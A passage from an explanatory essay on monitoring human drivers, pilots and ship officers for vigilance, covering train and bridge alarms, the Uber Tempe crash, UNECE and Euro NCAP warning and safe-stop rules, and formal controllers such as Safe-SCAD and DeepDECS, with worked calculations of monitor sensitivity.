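The weight of the driver's legs had most likely kept the pedal in position. As at Hinton, a second person on board did not make up for the failed check. The train's guard could have applied an emergency brake but did not.

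This is a failure of condition 1, that a "ready" verdict must imply a ready driver. The designers assumed that a person who loses consciousness also lets go. That is true only of some people in some positions, so a test with a driver who slumped the other way would have missed the problem. A vigilance device would probably have detected this case, given enough time before the curve, because an unconscious driver cannot press a button on request.

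### Pressing the button half asleep

Drowsy drivers are harder to detect, because someone who has pressed the same button thousands of times may be able to do it with very little attention, much as people switch off an alarm clock and go back to sleep. A press shows that the driver could hear or see the prompt and move a hand, but not that they noticed the last railway signal. The device's records cannot show how often drivers respond while drowsy, because those presses look the same as any others.

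The Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel had a similar habit, although they were awake. In both cases, people learned to respond to the prompt with an action only loosely connected to the task.

A railway can make the check harder to answer out of habit, for example by varying the interval between checks or linking them to the driving itself. Where the signalling system can stop a train that passes a red signal, the railway also has a backup that needs no information about the driver.

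### The alarm on a ship's bridge

A bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) applies the same idea to the officer on watch. It does not stop the ship. Instead, it calls other people, in a sequence laid down by the International Maritime Organization's 2002 performance standard:

1. After each reset, the system stays silent for 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting.
2. A visual signal then appears on the bridge.
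3. If the officer does not respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer will hear it.
5. Ninety seconds later, it sounds for other crew members who can help. Larger ships may allow up to three minutes for this step.

With the longest interval, the back-up officer hears no alarm until 12.5 minutes after the last reset. A ship travelling at 13 knots (24 km/h) covers 5 km in that time. The officer would still have plenty of time to act in the open sea, but very little in a narrow channel.

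The standard addresses the brake-shoe trick by requiring that holding a reset button down not delay the alarm. It still allows an "off" setting. International rules require the alarm to be on whenever the ship is under way at sea, but British investigators have found ships where it was not. In February 2015, the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland. The only officer on the bridge had been drinking, and nobody had switched the alarm on.

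In October 2017, the *Ruyter* ran aground on Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, after the master, who had been keeping watch alone, left the bridge. The vigilance alarm could have alerted the chief officer, but it was off. Under the standard, only the master should be able to change the alarm's setting. This is a sensible protection against a tired junior officer, but it doesn't help when the master is the one who needs checking.

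### One pilot in the cockpit

Airliners normally rely on the two pilots to monitor each other. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as today's flights. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety cannot currently be demonstrated. One main reason is that no available system detects an incapacitated pilot as well as a second pilot does.

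Detecting incapacitation as well as a colleague does is not a very demanding standard. In a 1971 simulator study that they cite, one pilot feigned subtle incapacitation, and the other took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice, or 90 seconds on average. But a colleague can notice many kinds of signs, including illogical inputs, sweating and a change in skin colour, and can ask a question if something seems wrong.

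Rutten and colleagues considered several replacements:

| Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Heart or brain sensors worn by the pilot | Pilots are unlikely to accept them |
| Cameras that measure eyelid closure | Doubtful reliability in all lighting and with sunglasses |
| Software that looks for illogical inputs | Long periods of cruise flight need no inputs |
| A prompt like a train's vigilance device | Risk of false alarms, missed cases and interference with flying |
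| Visits by cabin crew, for example every 15 minutes | Late detection, and no cabin crew on cargo flights |

If a crew member visits every 15 minutes, a pilot's collapse at a random moment goes unnoticed for 7.5 minutes on average, five times as long as the colleague in the simulator took to notice. Visits may also miss subtler problems. The crew member could ask the pilot a list of questions, but routine can weaken a spoken check just as it can weaken a button check, and according to the study, asking the same questions every time would probably not work well.

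Fatigue is probably the more common problem. European pilots surveyed for the project mentioned it more often than any other type of impairment, and many described having fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. In a simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had had microsleeps. The pilots also reported being bored throughout. The experiment had few participants. Having a second pilot does not prevent fatigue today, but it gives a sleepy pilot someone to talk to and someone who may notice the sleepiness.

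Manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have pilot monitoring but gave no details, so the researchers could not assess it. Their conclusion therefore does not establish that single-pilot cruising is dangerous. EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

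Aviation doctors have reached a similar view. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) describe the two-pilot cockpit as a main safeguard. In the version reprinted by a pilots' union, *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), they write that sensors and algorithms for detecting physical or mental incapacitation are either unavailable or not reliable enough. This is weak confirmation, since Simons also worked on the EASA project and the union has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

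### Waking the second pilot

Even with a perfect detector, the aircraft would have no working pilot for some time, and the autopilot would have to keep it safe until the resting pilot could take over. People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which lasted up to 35 minutes in research cited by Rutten and colleagues. Their own simulator experiment found no effect on crew performance, but it had too few participants to be very reassuring.

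EASA's existing guidance for short naps in the cockpit allows 20 minutes for recovery before the pilot takes control. Most pilots in one of the project's experiments found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic. A captain who wakes up to an emergency is unlikely to wait for the recovery period to end.

Some emergencies allow no recovery period. If the cabin loses pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

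The response to a failed check therefore depends on another person, who may not be ready either. The study describes how both pilots could be unavailable without either falling ill, if the pilot flying urgently needs the toilet before the resting pilot has recovered from sleep.

How difficult it is to stay safe without the person who failed the check (condition 3) depends on the vehicle:

| Vehicle | Response to a failed check | What makes it easier or harder |
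|---|---|---|
| Train | Brake to a stop | The track guides the train, and signalling normally keeps other trains away |
| Ship | Call another officer | There is often time to wake someone, except near land or other ships |
| Car | Warn the driver, then slow down or stop | Other traffic is close, and there is usually no second driver |
| Airliner with one pilot awake | Keep flying and wake the other pilot | It cannot stop, and the second pilot may need time to recover |

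A railway can use a crude vigilance check because braking a train by mistake just makes the passengers late. A car's monitor has to be faster than a train's. It also has to be right more often, because a car that stops by mistake in a motorway lane may cause the crash the monitor was meant to prevent.

### The test driver in Tempe

Companies that test automated cars employ people to watch the road and intervene. Unlike private motorists, these test drivers have training and a supervisor, and their job is mostly to pay attention. Even so, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

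The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 70 km/h at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Automated system | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Not yet aware of the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
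| 5.6 seconds | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave no alert when the pause began. In an emergency, the design relied on the test driver to notice the hazard unaided, as in a Level 2 car.

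Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put the phone. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and the NTSB concluded that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

A camera in the car had recorded all of this, but nothing analysed the images during the drive. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these occasional checks caught 18 test drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had never received a reprimand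 and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

A real-time monitor might have made little difference in the final seconds. A monitor using the EU's limit of 3.5 seconds would have warned her 2.5 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that she had to be braking hard about 2 seconds before the impact to stop in time, so she would have had roughly half a second to look up, understand the situation and brake.

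A monitor could have done much more to help earlier in the trip. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the test driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. A monitor would have had several chances to warn her, and a supervisor who received those warnings could have ended the drive.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's ineffective oversight of its test drivers and its lack of adequate measures against complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, while other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). The second person's main job had been to take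 notes, but they could also have spotted a hazard or told the driver to put the phone away.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The system combined the immediate warning used in cars with the alert to another person used on ships, although the supervisor could not take over the car. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to check that companies' test plans include adequate monitoring of the operator, according to The Nation Thailand.

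Uber also began leaving Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving, and stopped its own software from holding back braking in an emergency. It had previously switched Volvo's system off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulation, Volvo's system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash with no help from the driver, and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real results might have been worse.

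## What the vehicle does when the check fails

Because a mistaken stop on a motorway is dangerous, a car needs milder options than a train's automatic braking. Carmakers usually begin with the response that does the least harm if the driver was attentive after all, and go further only if the driver does not react:

| Response | Benefit if the driver is not ready | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
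| Warn | The driver may look up or hold the wheel | Annoyance |
| Make the car's safety systems more sensitive | The car brakes or corrects its steering earlier | Very little unless the car detects a danger |
| Slow down | The driver and the car both have more time | Delay, and faster traffic closing in from behind |
| Demand takeover | The driver starts driving again | An unnecessary handover, perhaps a hurried one |
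| Stop | The car no longer needs a driver | A stationary car, possibly in a live lane |
| Lock the feature out | The driver cannot misuse it again on that trip | An attentive driver loses the assistance |

Warning the driver first avoids most stops. In the earlier invented example, the monitor raised 135 alarms, 95 of them false, and missed another 10 inattentive drivers. If the car responded to every alarm without warning the driver first, and one response in ten failed, there were between 23 and 24 collisions, including 10 involving the missed drivers. If the car instead warns first and stops only when the driver doesn't answer, all but one of the 95 attentive drivers answer, as do 30 of the 40 inattentive ones. The car then makes 11 stops, of which about one fails, so there are about 11 collisions including the 10 missed drivers.

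That result is based on the assumption that everyone who answers the warning is ready. If half of the 30 just nudge the wheel and go back to their phones, there are 15 more collisions, for a total of about 26, which is worse than stopping at every alarm. Warning first also takes time, and at motorway speed there may not be enough.

### Earlier braking for a distracted driver

Without needing a reaction from the driver, the car can respond by triggering its collision warning or automatic emergency braking earlier. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points if either system triggers at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. The change must take effect within one second of any continuous look away from the road, well before a distraction warning would sound. Drivers cannot reset the sensitivity manually.

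At 90 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in 200 milliseconds. Starting to brake 5 metres earlier would reduce a 50 km/h impact to about 37 km/h, assuming hard braking at 9 m/s². That helps, though it will often not prevent the crash.

This response suits an unreliable monitor. If the monitor wrongly judges an attentive driver to be distracted, nothing happens unless the car also detects a likely collision. The car can therefore act after the driver has looked away for one second, whereas a chime that early would be intolerable. Euro NCAP applies the same idea to lane support, which must keep a distracted driver in the lane but may intervene less for an attentive one. Fewer unwanted interventions also give attentive drivers less reason to switch the system off.

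But earlier braking helps only with hazards the car detects. In the two BlueCruise crashes, the cars did not brake for the stationary vehicles, so a trigger set 200 milliseconds earlier would have made no difference.

For microsleep and sleep during assisted driving, Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives points for a warning combined with a longer following distance. At 130 km/h, one extra second of following distance is 36 metres. If the driver falls asleep while driving manually, Euro NCAP also accepts switching to assisted driving. A Level 2 system, which is safe only under supervision, then steers for someone who cannot supervise it. This is still better than nobody steering, if it is brief.

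### Slowing down

Slowing down leaves more room for every later response. In the lane-closure example with the lorry, the car detects the cones from 240 metres. At 65 km/h, it can travel 181 metres while waiting ten seconds for the driver, then brake gently at 4 m/s² and stop in another 41 metres. At 90 km/h, it does not have enough room to do both.

However, the car would have to slow down before it saw the cones, so it would have to do this whenever a lorry blocked its view and the driver seemed unready, even if there were no cones ahead. Traffic still travelling at 90 km/h would close in on it at about 7 metres per second.

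### The warning sequence in Regulation 171

UNECE's Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024, requires a Level 2 car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It defines a driver as disengaged when the system determines that the driver is currently unable to supervise and intervene, so the rules on disengagement apply based on the system's determination.

Above 10 km/h, the original version sets these deadlines for a driver who looks away and does not look back:

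| Latest time after looking away | Response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Eyes-on request, normally a visual signal with a sound or vibration | 181 metres |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, always with a sound or vibration | 289 metres |
| 13 seconds | Direct control alert, telling the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed | 469 metres |
| 18 seconds | Start of a safe stop | 650 metres |

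When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car must ask them to hold it again within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the camera confirms that their eyes are on the road. The car adds a sound or vibration at most 10 seconds later and starts to stop at most 10 seconds after that, so the stop begins within 25 or 30 seconds of the driver letting go. Stopping the car is much safer than switching off the steering assistance, which is how the sequence ended under the older Regulation 79.

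The eyes-off deadlines are still long for the lane closure. At 90 km/h, a driver who looks down as the cones come into range gets the first request 7.9 seconds before the car must brake. The direct control alert may come slightly too late, and the safe stop can certainly come too late. If the lorry hides the cones until they are 240 metres away, the first request comes only 1.5 seconds before the car must brake.

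The regulation lets the car skip stages or begin at a later one, so a carmaker can design a faster response. It also requires some responses to be immediate. For instance, the car must not begin a lane change while it is warning the driver about disengagement.

Other parts of the UNECE rules leave a lot to the carmaker. The car may cancel a request once the driver has looked back at the road for only 200 milliseconds, the same minimum that reset Ford's timer in the San Antonio crash. UNECE requires "strategies" for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look before the timer resets or issuing a request immediately, but it does not specify how many glances are too many. If the camera temporarily cannot detect where the driver is looking, the car only has to avoid leaving its lane, a looser rule than Euro NCAP's ten-second cut-off.

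### Hands-free driving under the newer amendments

The original regulation reserved its paragraphs on hands-free driving for later. The first amendments, the 01 series, allowed cars to skip hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). Under a United Nations notice (2025), these amendments became binding on 26 September 2025.

UN regulators adopted a further set of rules, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, had criticised the plan in January. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that a car may now overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation during hands-free driving on motorways and hands-on driving on any road, including city streets.

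Norway also had reservations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the Norwegian representative welcomed the stronger rules on driver monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which explains the motive for the amendments but is not evidence about crashes.

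According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a proposed supplement to the 01 series would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, letting cars skip hands-on requests there at up to 130 km/h. These roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier or other physical separation from oncoming traffic, and no level crossings or intersections. Regulators are due to vote on the supplement in November 2026.

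A hands-free car doesn't ask the driver to hold the wheel, so it lacks one of the two ways to start the warning sequence. If it also misclassifies a look at a phone as a look at the road, as in the Philadelphia crash, it won't trigger a warning or the stop that can follow one.

### A time budget at 130 km/h

This example combines several rules, although no single rule requires this sequence. A car is travelling at 130 km/h (about 36 metres per second) when the driver looks down and does not look up again. The distraction warning comes after 3.5 seconds, the EU's limit. Euro NCAP counts the driver as unresponsive if their gaze has not returned within 3 seconds of that warning.

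The last step is what Euro NCAP calls an emergency function. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from traffic ahead while slowing it to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h. The function must begin no later than 5 seconds after a "distinct warning phase" starts. In this example, that phase starts when the driver counts as unresponsive, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Event | Time since the driver looked down | Distance covered |
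|---|---|---|
| Distraction warning | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |
| Driver counts as unresponsive | 6.5 seconds | 235 metres |
| Emergency function begins | 11.5 seconds | 415 metres |
| Car comes to rest | 20.5 seconds | 578 metres |

If the driver looks down as the cones come into range at 400 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h reaches them before the emergency function begins. At 90 km/h, the car stops after 366 metres, 34 metres short of the cones. These distances assume the longest times each rule allows, which a carmaker can shorten. But even if the car started braking as soon as it classified the driver as unresponsive, it would need about 398 of the 400 metres at 130 km/h.

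A car that recognises the cones does not have to wait for this sequence, because its emergency braking can react to them directly. The budget matters most for hazards the car does not recognise, where a driver response that begins after 415 metres protects people only if the hazard is much further ahead.

### The takeover sequence at Level 3

The corresponding sequence in Regulation 157 is longer. The car warns an unavailable driver for up to 15 seconds, then issues a takeover request and waits at least 10 seconds before starting the safe stop. These steps can take 25 seconds or more, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 900 metres. The car must intensify the request within 4 seconds, and in a severe failure it may start the safe stop at once.

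This is less worrying than the 18 seconds in Regulation 171. A Level 3 car keeps monitoring the road and avoiding collisions throughout the sequence, and it may slow down to give the driver more time. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to monitor the road, so during the warnings there may be nobody to notice what the car has missed. Regulators would have good reason to demand faster responses at Level 2 than at Level 3, even though the Level 2 system is less capable.

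### Where the car stops

A safe stop can leave the car stationary in a live lane, like the car that the BlueCruise driver hit in San Antonio. Calinescu and colleagues describe stopping in a motorway lane as a last resort.

UNECE requires that if a Level 2 car can propose lane changes to the driver or start them itself, its safe stop on a motorway must be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane when this is possible and safe. Of the 15 points Euro NCAP gives for handling an unresponsive driver, 5 are for this ability. A car earns 3 points for moving one lane towards the slowest lane, 4 for reaching the slowest lane across up to two lanes, and all 5 for reaching the emergency lane or a breakdown spot.

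Changing lanes makes the stop harder to verify. A car that brakes in its own lane mainly has to account for what is ahead and directly behind, but one that crosses two lanes also has to detect fast traffic approaching in each of them. Condition 3, that the response keeps people safe without the driver, is therefore easier to prove for a stop in the same lane, although changing lanes may be safer in practice.

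### Lockouts and the IIHS ratings

Regulation 171 requires a lockout after prolonged disengagement, at the latest when the driver has caused a second safe stop. The driver then cannot use the assistance again until the car next starts. Euro NCAP's optional lockout is much stricter and takes effect after about three distractions in 30 minutes. Regulation 157 also requires the driver to restart the car after a safe stop before using the automation again.

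A lockout is meant to change what drivers do later, which is the concern of condition 4, and does nothing about the present hazard. A driver who was looking at a phone may well drive better after losing the assistance, but the loss can make a drowsy driver more dangerous, because they now have to do the steering. For them, a lockout makes more sense after the car has stopped or they have rested.

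IIHS, the insurers' research institute, wants systems to escalate their alerts and then, if the driver still doesn't respond, slow the car, call for help and lock the driver out of the system. In March 2024, it rated 14 Level 2 systems on this sequence and other safeguards. It rated none "good", one (Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive) "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". IIHS assessed safeguards and not crash records, so a poor rating does not mean that a system crashes more often.

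IIHS also wants drivers to initiate or confirm every lane change so that they stay involved, whereas the 02 series of UN Regulation 171 allows the car to initiate overtaking. A carmaker could therefore meet the UN rules and lose credit with IIHS for the same feature.

### Calculating the best response

Fixed deadlines are the same for every driver and situation. The Safe-SCAD project, which produced the attentiveness controller mentioned at the start, instead calculates a response for each situation. Calinescu and colleagues designed the first version for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. The software classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, based on the car's speed and DeepTake's prediction of how the driver would handle a takeover.

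A controller then chooses which alerts to sound and how fast to drive. Calinescu and colleagues construct it as follows:

1. They describe each situation by the driver's level, two alerts that can each be on or off, and two speeds. This gives 3 × 4 × 2, or 24, combinations.
2. They describe how the situation changes with a continuous-time Markov chain. This is a model in which each possible change has a rate, and a change with rate *r* happens within *t* seconds with probability 1 − e^(−*rt*), if no other change can happen first. If drivers regain attention after 5 seconds on average once an alert sounds, the rate is 0.2 per second, and 86% of them recover within 10 seconds.
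3. They list the possible controllers. When the driver is attentive, every controller turns off the alerts and returns to normal speed. The two other driver levels and eight settings of alerts and speed make 16 situations, and in each the controller can choose any of the eight settings. This gives 8¹⁶ controllers, or more than 10¹⁴.
4. They score a controller over a four-hour drive on risk, nuisance to the driver and progress with the journey. Software called a probabilistic model checker calculates the three scores from the Markov chain.
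5. They search for controllers that no other controller beats on one score without doing worse on another. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, found a close approximation of this set in under 100 seconds on a small desktop computer.

The result is a set of controllers to choose from. One might slow the car and sound both alerts as soon as attention drops, which lowers risk but annoys the driver. Another might start with a single alert and keep the normal speed. The carmaker must then decide how much annoyance or delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

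While the driver is not fully attentive, a timer also triggers the controller at intervals so it can try another response if the last one did not work. The search can therefore find an order of responses, including when to switch from alerting the driver to slowing the vehicle.

### Rates that engineers have to estimate

The scores depend on estimates of how quickly drivers lose and regain attention. Suppose a driver's attention lapses after 10 minutes on average and returns 5 seconds after an alert. The driver is then inattentive for 5 seconds in every 605, or about two minutes in a four-hour drive. If recovery takes 20 seconds instead, the figure rises to almost eight minutes, and a controller chosen using the 5-second estimate may be a poor choice.

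Drivers may react differently to each combination of alerts and speed, so with three driver levels and eight settings, the model can need up to 48 such rates. Calinescu and colleagues found little data in earlier experiments on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They propose collecting data from individual drivers and calculating a new controller when a driver's rates change significantly. That would help with drivers who get used to an alert, if the monitor can distinguish a real recovery from a quick look at the road.

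In a model with constant recovery rates, a driver who has ignored an alert for a minute is as likely to recover in the next second as one who has just heard it. That assumption may be reasonable for a driver reading a message, but not for one who has lost consciousness. Engineers could add a separate state for unconscious drivers, but they would then need rates for that state too.

Safe-SCAD also keeps the safe stop as a fallback. Its controller is meant to keep the driver attentive so that the car has to stop less often. Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake's accuracy of 83% to 96% sufficient because the car can keep itself safe throughout, by stopping if necessary. They plan to extend the approach to Level 2, where the same prediction errors would matter much more because a car may not detect that it needs to stop.

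### Including the monitor's errors

Safe-SCAD's Markov chain assumes that the controller receives the driver's true attentiveness level, but in practice the controller receives only a neural network's estimate. If the network classifies an inattentive driver as attentive, the controller turns off the alerts when the driver needs them. The design tries to reduce this risk by lowering the estimated level when the sensor data falls in a region where engineers have not verified the network's behaviour, but the guarantee does not account for the remaining errors.

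DeepDECS, a later method from Calinescu and colleagues, does include them. Engineers first test the network on labelled data and count how often it mistakes each level for another. They also run verification checks on individual predictions, such as whether a small change in the input would alter the answer, and count errors separately for predictions that pass and those that fail.

The Markov chain then contains both the driver's true attention level and the reported one. The controller may use only the reported level and the results of the checks, while the risk score uses the true level. The search can therefore find a controller that responds more cautiously when a report of "attentive" is doubtful than when it is reliable. Calinescu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on this driver problem and on a robot that has to avoid collisions.

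The guarantee now allows for the network's mistakes, but only at the rates measured in the test. The network might make more mistakes on the road, for example with drivers who try to fool it. The measured rates also depend on accurate labels, because counting errors requires knowing how ready each test driver really was.

### Deciding when to hand over

DeepDECS and Safe-SCAD manage the driver's attention before a takeover. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2014) addresses the timing of the takeover.

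Their method, like Seshia's later one for choosing what to monitor, maps the ways other traffic could force a failure and places checks at least a chosen number of steps before it. Here that number represents the driver's response time. Each check carries a penalty because unnecessary takeover requests are a nuisance, and the algorithm looks for the set with the lowest total penalty that covers every path to failure. The car hands control to the driver when it is about to reach one of these points.

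In the lane closure example, the method shows that a car cannot always wait until it sees the cones and still give the driver ten seconds' notice. If a lorry limits its view to 240 metres, a car at 90 km/h covers that distance in 9.6 seconds. It has to call the driver because its view is blocked, or slow down beforehand. Either choice means extra requests or delays when the lorry is not hiding any cones.

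The method takes the driver's response time as an input and assumes that the driver behaves correctly after the handover. A longer response time protects slower drivers, but it leads to earlier and more frequent requests, which drivers may start to ignore. A driver monitor could adjust the response time to what the driver is doing, say 4 seconds for watching the road and 12 for reading a book. The handover would then be early enough only if the monitor's estimate was right.

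## Does checking restore the assumption?

The lane-closure proof assumed that the driver would be ready. With a monitor on board, an engineer can replace that assumption with the four conditions derived earlier and argue as follows:

1. Whenever the monitor reports "ready", the driver is ready.
2. When a driver stops being ready, the monitor reports it early enough for the car to respond.
3. The response keeps the guarantee true without the driver.
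4. Premises 1 to 3 stay true once drivers have got used to the monitor.

Together these premises secure the guarantee, so everything depends on the evidence for them.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is false if it means that a "ready" verdict is right for every driver on every occasion. Some of the drivers on Volvo's test track watched the obstacle with their hands on the wheel and still hit it, and Ford's monitor classed both BlueCruise drivers as attentive just before their fatal crashes. The weaker claim that a "ready" verdict is usually right may well be true.

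Premise 2 holds only for some driver states. A camera can detect closed eyes within seconds, but a driver lost in thought may never trigger an alarm. At 130 km/h, braking can come too late even after a correct detection if the carmaker uses all the time the rules allow.

Premise 3 is most plausible for a Level 3 car that has detected the hazard and has room to stop, and least plausible at Level 2, where the car may not detect the hazard. Field evidence is also scarce. Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues, in *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS*, know of no data on how well emergency stops for unresponsive drivers work.

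The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Drivers in one long trial kept responding to reminders, but Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel, and some people defeat monitors on purpose. Drivers' beliefs also differ between makes, so results from one make's drivers may not apply to another's. In a survey the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makes.

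### How much unreadiness a silent monitor leaves

Premise 1 could be false and still be close enough to the truth to be useful. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose that drivers are unready 5% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the time when they are ready. Out of 100,000 moments of driving, the driver is ready in 95,000, and the monitor stays silent in 94,050 of those. It also stays silent in some of the 5,000 unready moments, depending on its sensitivity:

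| Sensitivity | Unready moments without an alarm | Share of silent moments in which the driver is unready |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 5,000 | 5% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 50 | 0.05% |
| 99.8% | 10 | 0.01% |

The formula for the last column is

*u(1 − s) / [u(1 − s) + (1 − u)(1 − f)],*

where *u* is the share of time in which drivers are unready, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate hardly affects the result. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the figure for 40% sensitivity would rise only from 3.1% to 3.4%. False alarms do their damage elsewhere, by triggering unnecessary responses and giving drivers a reason to silence the monitor.

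The sensitivity a monitor needs depends on the guarantee. The lane-closure proof used a 99% chance that the driver would cope, which would require a sensitivity of about 81%. If the design can tolerate an unready driver in only 1 of every 10,000 silent moments, the monitor needs a sensitivity of about 99.8%, which means missing no more than about one unready moment in 500.

Even a very good camera may never get that far. Suppose a fifth of unready states show no visible sign, as when a driver watches an obstacle and expects the car to brake. A camera that detected every visible case would still miss 1,000 of the 5,000 unready moments, so the driver would be unready in about 1% of silent moments.

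### Episodes and drivers

The 40% in the table resembles the minimum for the EU's drowsiness warning, but the European Commission counts drowsy episodes, while the table measures a share of time. Suppose a system detects four of ten drowsy episodes. If those four last 30 minutes each and the other six last 5 minutes each, the detected episodes make up 80% of the drowsy time. If the lengths are reversed, they make up 10%. A warning can also come late in an episode, and drowsiness is only one way of being unready. Using the legal minimum as a share of time is therefore a simplification, and the 3.1% is not an estimate for cars that pass the EU test.

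The table also averages over all drivers, but misses tend to cluster in particular people. A monitor might work poorly for someone because of their glasses or eye shape, or because their steering style hides drowsiness.

This matters when engineers rely on repeated checks. If a monitor with 90% sensitivity made its errors independently, it would miss an unready driver three times in a row only once in 1,000 cases. But suppose it always detects unreadiness in nine drivers out of ten and never in the tenth. Its average sensitivity is still 90%, and the average in the table is still 0.5%. For the tenth driver, though, repeating the check doesn't help, and a silent monitor leaves the same 5% as no monitor. Multiplying the chances of separate misses would therefore give the wrong answer for the drivers who cause most of the misses.

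### A dilemma

Even a perfect monitor would face an objection about what the car does when the check fails. Either the car can stay safe without the driver or it can't.

If the car can stay safe when the driver is unready, it must be able to do so from any moment onwards, because a driver can become unready at any moment. The engineer could then have proved the guarantee from the car's own abilities, without relying on the driver.

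The monitor may correctly report that the driver is asleep, but the report does not restore a safety guarantee that assumes an alert driver. It only signals to the car that the guarantee no longer applies.

On this view, monitoring is either unnecessary or insufficient for the proof. This dilemma is a good test of any design said to be safe because it monitors the driver, but it leaves out three things a monitor can do.

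### What a monitor can still add

First, a monitor can narrow the conditions under which the automation runs. The car may be safe without a driver only if it is slower or more limited. In the earlier example, where a lorry hid the cones, the car could wait for the driver and still stop gently by itself at 65 km/h, but not at 90 km/h. The designer could allow 90 km/h only while the monitor reports "ready" and have the car slow to 65 km/h otherwise, before any cones are in view. Only the proof for 90 km/h would then depend on the driver, and it would still need premises 1 and 2.

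Narrower conditions might have helped in the Philadelphia crash. In the work zone, BlueCruise neither reduced the speed it allowed nor required more attention from the driver. The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit, the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. A lower speed would have helped even though the monitor was wrong about the driver.

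Second, monitoring can make safe stops rarer. Calinescu and colleagues designed the Safe-SCAD system for this purpose. Suppose a fleet of Level 3 cars issues 10,000 takeover requests, and 500 of them end in a safe stop because the driver isn't ready. If a monitor detects 90% of these drivers beforehand, and a warning gets 80% of those ready in time, 360 stops become unnecessary and 140 remain. If one stop in 100 leads to a collision, expected collisions fall from 5 to 1.4.

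Third, some guarantees are probabilistic. An engineer who promises that collisions are rare, and not that they never happen, can use a lower rate of unreadiness directly. With the table's 5% unreadiness and 1% false alarm rate, and a monitor of 90% sensitivity, the earlier formula for 1,000 lane closures becomes

*collisions = 5 + 54.5f,*

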